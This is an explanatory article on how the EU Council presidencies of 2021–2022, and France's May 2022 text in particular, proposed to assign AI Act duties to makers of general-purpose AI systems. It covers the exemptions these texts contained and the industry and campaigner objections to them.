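# The French Council presidency's 2022 proposals on general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

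## Why the first drafts of the AI Act left general-purpose AI out

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, agreed on the text in December 2023, and it was published in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024. During the negotiations, lawmakers added rules on general-purpose AI systems, which can serve many uses and which other companies build into their own products. The Commission's proposal had no article on these systems. In May 2022 France, then chairing the Council, proposed the first binding duties in the Council's draft for their makers.

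The proposal concerned who should be responsible when someone puts a general-purpose AI system to a risky use. The Commission had not addressed this question directly. Slovenia, which chaired the Council before France, had taken the position that whoever chose the use should be responsible, not the system's maker. This position followed fairly naturally from the Commission's design of the Act, which classifies AI by its intended purpose.

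### Sorting AI by purpose

The European Commission considered mandatory requirements for every AI system regardless of risk, but rejected the idea. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) placed the main obligations on what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, those likely to pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights. The Commission also proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to set light disclosure requirements for chatbots and deepfakes. It left most other AI to voluntary codes of conduct.

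A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. The proposal defines this purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An inspector would establish the purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. The European Commission took this approach from product safety law and concluded that a system's function alone does not determine its risk class. Software that ranks texts may be harmless in a library catalogue but high-risk when an employer uses it to rank applicants.

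A system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be part of a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, that already needed an outside safety check before sale. Or it could stand alone and have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The Commission could add purposes to the list within those areas.

Under these drafts, the provider of a high-risk system had to manage risks throughout the system's life and to train and test it on data that were relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. It had to write technical documentation and instructions, build in automatic logging and the means for human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system then had to undergo a conformity assessment, which is a check that it meets these requirements. For most Annex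 III systems, the provider did this check itself without an outside body (termed "internal control" in the Act); remote biometric identification was the exception. The provider also had to affix the CE mark, enter Annex III systems in an EU database, monitor performance after sale and report serious incidents within 15 days. The organisation using the system, called the "user" in these drafts, had much lighter duties. It had to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs it controlled.

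Many of the proposal's duties for providers also depended on a system's intended purpose, so without one there was no standard for measuring compliance with them. Article 9 required providers to test against thresholds suited to the intended purpose. Article 10 required their data to reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the purpose required it. The proposal also defined foreseeable misuse as a departure from the intended purpose.

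### One model, three customers

Suppose a company trains a large language model and licenses it to three firms. A publisher uses it to summarise articles, a recruitment agency builds a tool on it to rank job applications, and an education firm uses it to mark exams. All three products use the same model, but only the recruitment and exam-marking products are classed as high-risk.

The model itself is harder to classify. If only the licensor's own documentation counts, and the licensor advertises a tool for working with text, then the model is not high-risk and its maker has almost no obligations. The recruitment agency is the provider of a high-risk system and has to show that the training data were representative and free of errors, though it has never seen them. The licensor has seen the data but does not know which jobs, countries or applicants the tool will deal with, so it cannot test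 the tool for those uses.

Classifying the model as high-risk merely because it could be used in hiring would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's aim of placing burdens only where high risk is likely. The same reasoning would apply to possible uses in exams and policing, so the licensor would have to test the model for every area in Annex III, including for purposes it had not chosen and customers it might never have. The publisher would presumably pay its share of the cost through the licence fee.

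*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) points out that a general-purpose system is hard to fit into any of the Act's risk categories because, by definition, it has no specific purpose that would place it in one. The paper was written after ChatGPT had made this problem familiar, but it already existed in 2021. The Commission came closest to addressing it in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles. According to *The Future of AI Regulation in Europe and Its Global Impact* (2021), published by the law firm Clifford Chance a month after the proposal, the recitals seem to count suppliers of pre-trained models among "third parties", a term the proposal did not define. The proposal therefore seemed to touch on companies that licensed out such models, but it did not clearly make them providers.

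### How the Council works on a bill

The Parliament and the Council each agree on their own version of a Commission proposal before they negotiate with each other. Member states' governments take turns holding the Council presidency, each chairing its meetings for six months. Portugal held the presidency when the Commission proposed the AI Act, followed by Slovenia in July 2021, France in January 2022 and the Czech Republic in July 2022.

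Officials below ministerial level do most of the Council's work on a bill. The AI Act went to the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, where officials from every government go through a bill article by article and send in written comments. The presidency then redrafts the bill and circulates a compromise text, with additions in bold and deletions struck through, which the officials review in turn. Once the presidency thinks it has enough support, it takes the text to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors in Brussels, and then to the ministers. If they agree, the text becomes the Council's general approach, its position for the negotiation with Parliament. Until then, a compromise text is a non-binding proposal from the presidency, and the next presidency can drop it.

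The presidency has to broker a deal among 27 governments while remaining one of them, with industries and views of its own, and these two roles can conflict. The Austrian Parliament's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2021), a register of the documents on the bill that reached Vienna, lists France among the governments that had commented on the first 29 articles by November 2021, and also lists a further batch of French comments. Slovenia, which then held the presidency, is not among those governments. Three months later, the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a table of comments on the later articles from 21 governments, includes Slovenia but not France, which was by then doing the drafting. A French compromise text should therefore be read with caution as a statement of French national policy, since some of what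 is in it may be there because other governments wanted it.

### Slovenia's Article 52a

Under Slovenia's presidency, the working party met eight times on the bill between July and mid-November 2021, and ministers held an informal session on it in October. Eighteen governments sent written comments. The presidency then issued the first compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November. The presidency had run out of time to redraft Articles 8 to 22, so the requirements for high-risk systems stayed almost as the Commission had written them, but it added a new title on general-purpose AI systems, consisting of one article, 52a.

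A new recital, 70a, described general-purpose AI systems as "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, question answering and translation. The decisive change was in the definitions, where Slovenia added to the Commission's wording on intended purpose that general-purpose systems "shall not be considered as having an intended purpose". Since the high-risk class depended on intended purpose, a general-purpose system could not be in it. The four paragraphs of Article 52a set out the consequences.

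Under paragraph 1, which dealt with the maker, placing a general-purpose system on the market, putting it into service or using it did not "by themselves only" bring it under the Act. On this wording, the exemption covered the whole regulation, including the disclosure duty for chatbots, so the licensor in the example could have sold its model to all three customers with no obligations under the Act.

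Paragraph 2 put the duties on whoever supplied the purpose. Anyone who marketed a general-purpose system under their own name for a purpose that the Act regulated, or put it into service or used it for one, counted as the provider of the regulated system. Because use alone was enough, an employer that set a general model to rank applicants became a provider and took on the technical file, the conformity assessment and a provider's other duties, while an employer that bought a finished hiring tool and used it as instructed had only the light duties of a user.

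Paragraph 3 applied the same rule to anyone who integrated a general-purpose system into another AI system with a regulated purpose, "with or without modifying it". The recruitment agency would therefore have been responsible for the finished tool even if it had never modified the model. Under paragraph 4, these rules applied whether or not the general-purpose system was open source.

Slovenia also closed a gap in Article 28, which sets out when another business takes over the provider's role. The Commission's proposal had covered businesses that put their own name on a high-risk system, changed its purpose or substantially modified it. Slovenia added businesses that make a system high-risk by changing its purpose.

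The only expectation left on the maker was a sentence in recital 70a, under which providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate, "as appropriate", with the companies that had to comply. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own, and Article 52a had no matching clause. The licensor could therefore have declined to answer the recruitment agency's questions about its training data.

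*How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, an academic commentary from Brussels Privacy Hub, describes the Slovenian presidency's proposal as excluding all general-purpose systems from the Act's scope. Open Future's short notice, *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), adds that they are excluded unless someone uses them in combination with high-risk applications. Most of the proposed article deals with this exception. A general-purpose system would come under the Act as soon as someone gave it a regulated purpose, and only its maker would stay outside throughout.

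There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because whoever chooses how a system is used is often the only one who knows what that use is. Similarly, product law does not require steelmakers to certify the cranes built with their steel. The comparison is limited, though, because a crane builder can test the steel it buys, while the buyer of a language model usually cannot inspect its training data.

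The French presidency deleted Article 52a six months later. The Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) of 13 May reprints the deleted wording near the end, directly after the articles that were to replace it.

### France takes the chair

On 11 January 2022, the working party examined in detail the draft that France had inherited from Slovenia. Two days later, the French presidency circulated its own first draft text, which covered the requirements for high-risk systems that Slovenia had not got to. Statewatch (2022), a civil liberties organisation, published the document later that month. France then continued through the bill in instalments.

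The instalment containing Article 52a came on 15 February. By then France had the written comments of the 21 governments on that part of the bill, but it did not yet offer new wording. The Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) of that date, which covered Articles 40 to 52, reports in the last line of its summary of changes that Article 52a had moved to 4a and was still under review. Slovenia had put the article after the transparency rules, which came after the requirements for high-risk systems. As Article 4a it would stand near the front of the Act, before the banned practices. The renumbering changed nobody's duties, but the presidency had evidently not accepted Slovenia's answer as final.

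For the next two months, the Council's working party worked mainly on other parts of the bill. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the French progress report of 16 May, lists meetings on 22 February and on 10 and 22 March, and a joint session with justice and home affairs experts on 7 April. On 20 April, the Parliament's two lead members on the bill, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, published their own draft report. The working party met again on 28 April to discuss the national authorities that oversee conformity checks and the reporting of serious incidents, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. By then, France had two months left in its presidency and had redrafted most of the bill, but it had not yet proposed its own text on general-purpose AI.

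## What the French text of May 2022 would have required

On 13 May 2022 the French presidency circulated its own text on general-purpose AI, Council document 9029/22. It filled about three pages of the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022) and contained a definition, three articles, an exemption for smaller firms and a recital. The maker of a general-purpose system would take on some of a high-risk provider's duties, while whoever built a high-risk product on that system would keep all of them. The presidency said it wanted a better balance between the two and a fair division of responsibility along the value chain. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), published the same day, described the result as "a subset of the value chain obligations". The working party discussed the text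 on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

Many of the duties are listed in the document only by article number, such as 16aa and 16e. The text of those articles is in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* of 15 June 2022 (document 10069/22), which has the same title but consolidates the redraft of the whole bill.

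### Which systems the draft covered

Article 3(1b) defined a general-purpose AI system as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions". Its open-ended list of examples included speech recognition, translation and video generation. The definition set no threshold for model size, training data or abilities, so it covered a modest speech-to-text engine as well as a large language model.

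Slovenia's recital had described systems "able to perform" such functions. France's definition depended instead on what the provider intended, which gave providers some control over whether the new duties applied to them. A company could have trained a versatile language model, sold it only as a customer-service assistant and argued that it had never intended general functions. On that argument, the model's intended purpose would not have been high-risk, so the company would have escaped the duties. An inspector could have disputed this if the company's advertising or technical documentation described a general tool.

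The definition applied however a system reached the market, "including as open source software". Slovenia had also treated open and proprietary systems alike, by exempting both. A provider could be covered without charging for its system, but the June text ties supply on the market to commercial activity. Volunteers who published a model for anyone to download might therefore have argued that they had not placed it on the market. A company that gave its model away to win customers for its paid services would have had a weaker case.

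Under Article 4b, the main duties applied only to general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems or as components of them. The draft did not require that anyone had used the system that way, or specify how likely such use had to be. Almost any language model meets this test, since it can rank job applications, mark exams or help an official examine an asylum claim. A system that only generates background music would probably not have met it.

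Article 4a required makers of general-purpose AI to follow the Act's bans and its disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes, from which Slovenia's wording had exempted them. Their only other duties under the Act were those in Article 4b. All these duties applied even if the maker supplied only a pre-trained model or the customer planned to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular task).

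### What the maker would have had to do

Article 4b(1) took over most of the requirements for high-risk systems:

- **Article 9:** run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, covering health, safety and fundamental rights.
- **Article 10:** use relevant and representative data, as free of errors and as complete as possible, and examine them for bias.
- **Article 11:** write technical documentation on how the system was built, trained and tested.
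- **Article 13, in part:** supply instructions that state the system's capabilities, limits, accuracy, foreseeable risks and maintenance needs.
- **Article 15:** reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against manipulated training data.

Most of these requirements depend on a system's intended purpose, which is why Slovenia had left general-purpose systems out. France addressed this in Article 4b(6), which required the maker to read every reference to the intended purpose as a reference to the system's *possible* use as a high-risk system or component.

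This made the requirements applicable on paper, but it is unclear how far they went. Under Article 10, for instance, the data had to suit the setting of use. A language model could be used for hiring in Portugal or exam marking in Finland, and its maker could not collect representative data for every possible setting. Two provisions would have softened the duty. Article 4b required makers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9 covered only risks that a maker could reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. A maker could have argued that, under these provisions, it only had to test for the common risks and warn about the rest. The draft included no method for choosing which possible uses to test.

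Article 4b(2) added nine provisions by number. In plain words, the maker had to:

- put its name and contact details on the system or its documentation (16aa);
- carry out a conformity assessment before sale (16e);
- register the system in the EU database (16f);
- correct, withdraw or recall a system that broke the rules (16g);
- affix the CE mark (16i);
- demonstrate compliance when a national authority asked (16j);
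- appoint a representative in the EU, if it was based elsewhere and had no identifiable importer (25);
- draw up an EU declaration of conformity (48);
- monitor the system's performance after sale (61).

The maker would carry out the conformity assessment itself, using a shortened form of internal control. Under points 3 and 4 of Annex VI, it would compare its technical documentation with the requirements, then check that its development process and its monitoring after sale matched that documentation. This would be enough even for an image-recognition system that a customer could turn into remote biometric identification, although the finished product might need an outside assessment. The maker would also have to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. In the June text, breaches of duties like these carried fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's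 worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

Article 4b(5) dealt with the problem that the Slovenian text had left to a recital. It required the maker to cooperate with companies that wanted to offer its system as a high-risk system, or as part of one, and to give them the information they needed to comply. The parties had to preserve intellectual property and trade secrets "as appropriate". Recital 12aa repeated the call for cooperation and extended it to national authorities. A downstream provider could thus have cited a legal duty if the maker ignored its questions, but the clause did not set out how to settle a dispute over what counted as a trade secret.

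### What France left out

The maker would not have had to comply with Article 12 on automatic logging, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 17 on quality management systems or Article 62 on reporting serious incidents.

The presidency did not explain its selection, though the case for leaving out human oversight is easy to reconstruct. Oversight depends on who reads the output and what they decide with it, and the maker of a language model cannot design the interface a recruiter uses to overrule a ranking. A similar case applies to logging, because the downstream provider can record the model's inputs and outputs, although it may not be able to record changes inside a model that runs on the maker's servers.

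The omission of incident reporting is harder to defend. A single fault in a model can appear in dozens of products. The maker already had to monitor its system and is well placed to notice the pattern, but the French text required only the downstream providers to report, each to the authorities of the country where the incident happened.

### Excluding high-risk uses

Article 4c exempted a provider from Article 4b if it had explicitly excluded "any high-risk uses" in the instructions or other accompanying information. "Any" most naturally means that the exclusion had to cover every high-risk use, so a provider that wanted to serve recruiters but not the police would have remained subject to Article 4b.

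The provider had to exclude high-risk uses in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Read literally, this condition defeats the exemption. Article 4b only covers systems that may be used for high-risk purposes. Once the provider forbids those purposes, every such use is misuse, so any provider that needs the exemption already has reason to think its system may be misused.

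A court would probably have looked for another reading, because courts try to give every provision some effect. Article 4c(3) supports one, since it required a provider that detected or learned of "statistically significant trends of market misuse" to take all necessary measures against further misuse. That duty would have had little point if the mere possibility of misuse had already cancelled the exclusion. On this reading, "sufficient reasons" would mean evidence about real customers, such as support requests from personnel departments that wanted to rank applicants.

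This second reading preserves the exemption but favours providers that do not look for misuse. A valid exclusion removed the Article 4b duties, including monitoring after sale, and Article 4c(3) did not oblige the provider to search for misuse. A company that ran its model on its own servers might come across evidence of misuse in the ordinary course of business, but one that had released its model for download would see much less and so have fewer reasons to doubt its exclusion. The draft also did not define a statistically significant trend or specify whether the Article 4b duties returned once the provider found one.

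Some makers could have met the condition. A firm that licenses a speech-recognition engine to six broadcasters, for example, knows its customers and can write the ban into their contracts. The maker of a language model sold to thousands of businesses might have been able to rely on such a ban at launch, but hardly after the model's use in hiring or education became common knowledge. The most general systems would therefore have had the weakest claim to the exemption, if an authority was willing to challenge the maker's good faith.

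### The exemption for smaller firms

Article 55a(3) exempted micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from Article 4b, with no condition about good faith or misuse. The bill took its size classes from Commission Recommendation 2003/361/EC, which defines a medium-sized enterprise as having fewer than 250 staff and either annual turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. A controlling parent company's figures also count, so a large group could not have avoided Article 4b by moving its model into a small subsidiary.

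These limits, based on headcount and finances, are a reasonable guide to how much paperwork a firm can handle, but a poor guide to what its model can do or how many products depend on it. A company with 60 employees and rented computing power could train a capable model, license it to hundreds of businesses and have no duties under Article 4b, while a manufacturer with 5,000 employees could face the full list of duties for releasing a modest translation tool.

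The exemption also shifted compliance work to other firms. The duty to cooperate was part of Article 4b, so a small maker did not have to answer its customers' questions, though the recital still encouraged it to. Small firms that built high-risk products had no similar exemption. Article 55a exempted only microenterprises, and only from the quality management system requirement. A start-up that built a hiring tool on another start-up's model would have had to meet almost all the requirements with no right to information from the model's maker.

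### A hypothetical CV-screening tool

In a hypothetical case, a firm with 2,000 employees licenses a language model to a start-up with 15. The start-up turns the model into a tool that screens CVs and sells it to employers under its own name. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the tool is high-risk, and the start-up is its provider under both the Slovenian and the French texts.

| Duty | Slovenia, November 2021 | France, May 2022 |
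|---|---|---|
| Risk management, data quality, accuracy and security | Start-up | Model maker and start-up |
| Technical documentation and conformity assessment | Start-up | Model maker and start-up |
| CE mark and registration | Start-up | Model maker and start-up |
| Logging, human oversight and quality management | Start-up | Start-up |
| Reporting serious incidents | Start-up | Start-up |
| Giving the start-up the information it needs | Nobody (recital only) | Model maker, subject to trade secrets |
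| Following the instructions and monitoring use | Employer | Employer |

The French text left all the start-up's duties in place, made a second company responsible as well, and gave the start-up a right to that company's help. The usefulness of that right would have depended on the trade-secrets clause. The model maker could hardly have withheld its accuracy figures, because Article 13 required it to publish them in the instructions. But it might have resisted describing its training data in detail, which is the information the start-up most needs when it checks its tool for bias.

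The CE mark on the model would have been of limited use to the start-up. It would have certified only that the model, by the model maker's own assessment, met the reduced list of requirements in Article 4b. It would not have shown that the model was fit to judge job applicants.

If the model maker's licence forbids all high-risk uses and this exclusion is valid, the model maker has no obligations under Article 4b and the start-up has no claim to information. The start-up is still the provider of a high-risk system, and it has also broken its licence. If the start-up had described its plan to the model maker's sales staff before signing, the exclusion could be challenged, because the model maker would have had a specific reason to expect misuse. However, one such customer is not a statistically significant trend, so the duty to act under Article 4c(3) might not have applied.

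If the model maker instead has 100 employees and a turnover of €10 million, it is exempt regardless of what its licence allows or what it knows about its customers. The start-up is then in roughly the same position as under Slovenia's text, except that the model maker must still observe the bans and the disclosure rules.

If the original large firm releases the model as open source, the duties in the table still apply, but several become difficult to perform, and the draft made no allowance for this. The firm can publish documentation and instructions once for everybody, but it cannot easily monitor a model that runs on other people's computers or recall copies they have already downloaded.

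The employer might also skip the start-up and use the general model directly to rank applicants. The deleted Article 52a had expressly made such an employer a provider. Article 23a of the consolidated text would probably have done so anyway, because it kept Slovenia's rule that anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes a provider. But a general-purpose system arguably has no intended purpose to change, so the deletion made the employer's status less certain.

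### The consolidated text of June

The presidency consolidated parts of the text on 15 June and described its changes to them as mostly minor and technical, apart from a thorough revision of the measures to support innovation. Statewatch's news item on the consolidated text lists the main changes to the articles, none of which concerns general-purpose AI. The exclusion in Article 4c and the exemption for smaller firms stayed the same in substance.

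The Council of the EU made some adjustments to Article 4b and the provisions around it. The May text would have required makers to describe human oversight measures in their instructions, although Article 14 did not apply to them. The June text removed this requirement. A new sentence in Recital 12aa explained that general-purpose systems may be high-risk systems by themselves or components of others. The Council also extended the rules on technical standards to these systems, so that a maker which followed an official standard would be presumed to comply. The standards could eventually have specified which possible uses to test, but this left the decision to whoever wrote them.

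The change with the most potential was to Article 67, which let a national authority act against a high-risk system that complied with the Act but still endangered health, safety or fundamental rights. The June text extended this power to general-purpose systems. The authority could require the provider to remove the risk or withdraw the system. The wording seems to cover systems whose makers were exempt from Article 4b, including small firms, because a system with no requirements to meet is compliant. An exempt maker would have had no duty to test its model beforehand, but an authority could have intervened after finding a danger.

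Agence Europe reported that the working party discussed the consolidated text on 17 June. In the Council of the EU's *AIA CZ Options Paper 17 June 2022* (2022), the incoming Czech presidency then asked the other governments to work from that text at their meeting on 5 July. It planned to present its own redraft before the end of July.

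## The objections, and how the Council changed the text by December 2022

When the Czech Republic took over the Council presidency in July 2022, trade associations wanted the Council to drop the French articles on general-purpose AI. Some campaigners and Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead members on the bill, wanted heavier duties. The Czech presidency kept the articles, but in September it postponed the decision on what makers would have to do, and ministers adopted this approach in December.

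### The industry argument

On 27 September 2022, ten trade associations led by BSA, which represents business software companies, asked the EU institutions to reject the proposals. According to BSA (2022), the rules would abandon the Act's focus on risk and burden harmless systems with "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations". They would also harm open-source development and slow the use of AI in Europe. Other companies and associations made overlapping points. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

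1. A general-purpose system creates a high risk only when someone uses it for a high-risk purpose.
2. Its maker often cannot know or control what customers do with it.
3. Most customers use it for harmless purposes.
4. Duties on the system itself are therefore costly, fall mostly on harmless AI and break with the risk-based approach.

OpenAI, the developer of the language model GPT-3, relied on the first premise in a seven-page paper that it sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. OpenAI wrote in the paper, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" (quoted in eDiscovery Today, *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023). Perrigo (2023) reported on the paper the following June in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that set out to apply AI to a high-risk use.

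This premise is true of the harm, since nobody loses a job offer because of a language model until someone uses it. But the defect that causes the harm may be in the model from the start. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit organisation that works on AI risks. Its paper *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) gives the example of a general-purpose system in which researchers had found anti-Muslim bias. Such a bias could spread to news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, and a single failure could affect hundreds of products. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act* announces a later policy brief with more than 50 signatories, which also argued that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and should not be exempt. The first premise is a good reason to regulate the recruiter's tool, but it does not show that the model's maker should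 have no duties.

The United States government pressed the second premise in an informal position paper of October 2022, *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions*. It warned that it would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible" for all makers to meet the risk-management duties. A maker may know little about how or where a customer uses its system. The government asked the Council to separate the maker's responsibilities from those of companies that use its system to build high-risk AI, and objected that the draft did not account for how much control a particular maker had over later uses.

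The Future of Life Institute had already replied to this argument in May. Product safety law commonly considers reasonably foreseeable use, and the institute thought developers were best placed to estimate how their own systems would be used and misused, though it accepted that they could not foresee every use. How much a developer needs to know also depends on the duty. It cannot judge whether a tool suits a particular Portuguese employer's job applicants, but it can document its training data and protect the model against manipulation without knowing who its customers are. If control over use is the criterion, as the US non-paper suggests, a company that runs its model on its own servers should arguably have more duties than one that releases it for download.

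Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director general of the trade association DigitalEurope, made the third point to Williams in *Inside Europe's fight for ethical AI*, a *New Statesman* article from the last weeks of the French presidency. She said most companies deploying general-purpose AI would not use it for high-risk purposes, and asked whether they should have to go through all the requirements. The French text would not have required this of them, because Article 4b placed the duties on their supplier. But she had a point about the draft's breadth, because it would have covered even a language model with hardly any customers in hiring or policing.

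She also said that "some of the estimates" for making one AI product compliant ranged from €100,000 to €300,000. She thought the Commission's estimate was too low because it assumed average IT salaries instead of the higher pay of compliance officers. Williams does not say whose estimates these were. They also appear to concern AI products in general, whereas the French text gave makers of general-purpose systems a shorter list of duties. A maker with 300 paying customers could have recovered €300,000 by charging each of them €1,000, but an open-source developer without paying customers could not have recovered any of the cost. The exemption for smaller firms would have covered many such developers, however.

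Open source was the hardest case for the draft. Brookings (2022), an American think tank, argued in August that the Council's proposal would create legal liability for open-source models and so undermine their development. The trade associations went further, claiming that developers would have to comply "at all phases of development, regardless of market placement and risk definition" (quoted in Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI*, 2022). This was an exaggeration, because Article 4b covered only systems with a possible high-risk use, and the July draft exempted research and development that did not lead to a system's release on the market.

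The French text's risk-based approach sorted systems by their possible uses instead of their intended ones. Because so many systems had a possible high-risk use, the test did little to separate them by risk. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a related criticism of the final Act, calling its category of general-purpose AI models inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. BusinessEurope (2022), a European business federation, predicted that broad regulation would cut Europe off from systems that use general-purpose AI in high-risk areas. The exclusion clause in Article 4c makes this prediction more plausible, because a maker could escape Article 4b by forbidding all high-risk uses. If the large makers had all done so, European recruiters and medical device firms would have lost licensed access to their models.

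Both camps appealed to the same principle. In *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'*, Morrison (2022) quotes BSA's Matteo Quattrocchi, who wanted each duty to fall on whoever was best placed to meet it. The Future of Life Institute wanted the original developers to have duties because they were best suited to assess their systems. Applied to each duty separately, the principle supports dividing the work between the two companies, as France had tried to do, and gives little support to exempting either.

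### The case that the duties were too light

Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Williams that the French proposal was a big improvement on Slovenia's, which had "dumped all the effort and liability on small downstream deployers". She welcomed the duty to share information, because a company that uses a model through an online interface cannot see how it works, so it struggles to find or fix the model's errors. But she thought the exception for trade secrets "could pretty much render this duty non-existent".

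Edwards also criticised the omission of Article 14 on human oversight. She conceded that makers of general-purpose AI would find this duty extremely hard to meet, but pointed out that deployers could do little on their own either. For example, a recruiter can add a button that overrides a ranking, but needs some explanation of the ranking to know when to press it, and that explanation may depend on the model. This suggests that the maker and the deployer should have shared the duty.

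Benifei also welcomed the move away from a full exemption. He objected that the systems would have to meet only some of the requirements, that makers would assess themselves and that small and medium-sized firms were exempt. He wanted general-purpose systems to meet every requirement in the Act. He did not explain to Williams how a maker could meet requirements that depend on a purpose it does not know.

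The Future of Life Institute published its recommendations before it had seen the French text, so they are not a reply to it. The duties it proposed were in some ways more lenient than the French ones. It demanded full compliance only with Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and compliance with the other requirements "to the fullest extent possible". But it was much stricter about checking. It wanted a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state authorises to assess products, to examine the maker's quality management and technical documentation before release. The institute believed this would also reduce the work for the hundreds of companies that build on such systems.

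Like the maker, an outside assessor would have had the problem of deciding which possible uses to test. But the maker, which saved money by testing fewer uses, would no longer have made that decision.

### What Germany asked

The Czech presidency began with a debate on 5 July about four disputed parts of the bill: the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, enforcement and the exclusion for national security. General-purpose AI was not among them. The presidency's second compromise text, which the working party discussed on 20 July, kept Articles 4a to 4c almost as France had written them. Governments had until 2 September to comment.

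On 19 September, the Council of the European Union circulated comments from Germany, which Germany described as preliminary. Germany welcomed the new definition but objected that a system's status seemed to depend solely on what its provider intended. The draft did not specify when an authority should establish this intention, who should do so, or whether the provider's own view would settle the matter. Germany suggested that the definition should not rest on intention alone.

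It also asked where multi-purpose AI ended and general-purpose AI began, and how many systems would still fall under the normal rules if every system with more than one specific purpose counted as general-purpose. This mattered because Article 4a limited general-purpose systems to the shorter list of duties in Article 4b. The maker of a tool for ranking applicants and marking exams might have called it general-purpose to avoid the rules on logging and human oversight.

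On Article 4b, Germany asked who would decide whether a system "may be used" for high-risk purposes. If the provider decided alone, it could avoid the rules with a disclaimer such as "Not intended for high-risk uses as defined by the EU's AI Act". Article 4c allowed providers to exclude high-risk uses in much this way, provided they did so in good faith, but Germany did not comment on that article.

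Germany also wanted a clear rule that if a maker later gave its own general system a high-risk purpose, it would have to meet all the high-risk requirements. It asked how anyone would ensure compliance if an employer, without becoming a provider, used a general image-recognition system to analyse photographs of job applicants. The deletion of Slovenia's article had left that case uncertain.

Germany did not ask the Council to delete the articles. There seems to be no public comment in which another government did, and France does not seem to have published any comments on the Czech drafts.

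### The September redraft

On 23 September the Council of the European Union circulated the second part of the third Czech text, which considerably changed the French scheme. General-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses would no longer have to meet a list of requirements directly. The Commission would first adopt implementing acts (detailed rules made under powers in the law) to "specify and adapt" the high-risk requirements for them. It would have to take account of the systems' characteristics, technical feasibility, and market and technological developments. The presidency's cover note said the Commission would base the rules on a detailed impact assessment, but Article 4b did not mention one.

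The Commission had to adopt the implementing acts within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, but the requirements would start only when those acts applied. Article 4b had no fallback, so if the Commission was late, makers would not have to meet the requirements in the meantime.

The Czech redraft also widened the list of possible requirements from the articles France had selected in the chapter on high-risk systems to the whole chapter, including logging and human oversight. The wording partly met Edwards's and Benifei's objections, but the Commission could adapt each requirement, and heavy adaptation might have left little of it. How far the Commission could adapt the requirements was debatable, since EU law lets implementing acts fill in a law's details but not change its essential elements.

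Other changes tightened the exceptions. A provider now had to exclude "all" high-risk uses, where the French text had said "any". The duty to act against misuse no longer depended on "statistically significant trends", so misuse by a single customer could trigger it. However, the provider's response only had to be proportionate to the scale and seriousness of the misuse. The presidency also narrowed the exemption for small and medium-sized firms so that larger companies could not avoid Article 4b by using them as partner or linked enterprises. The Commission could now specify what information makers had to share with downstream providers.

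Germany's main points remained unanswered. The definition still depended on the provider's intention, and the text still did not specify who would decide whether a system had a possible high-risk use.

### From October to the general approach

In comments that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 October, Belgium supported Danish proposals to make the scheme more useful to downstream companies. It wanted makers to register general-purpose systems in the EU database. Article 4b already referred to a registration duty, but Article 51, which set out that duty, covered only high-risk systems. Once a system was registered, downstream providers could rely on the database entry if trade secrets prevented the maker from sharing information, and could refer to the maker's conformity assessment instead of starting a new one. Only the authorities would see the confidential material. This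 would have saved a start-up some paperwork, but it would not have let it check the training data for bias.

Belgium also wanted to require the Commission to specify, within 18 months, what information makers had to share. It asked the Council to clarify that makers could sign up to voluntary codes of conduct and join regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision.

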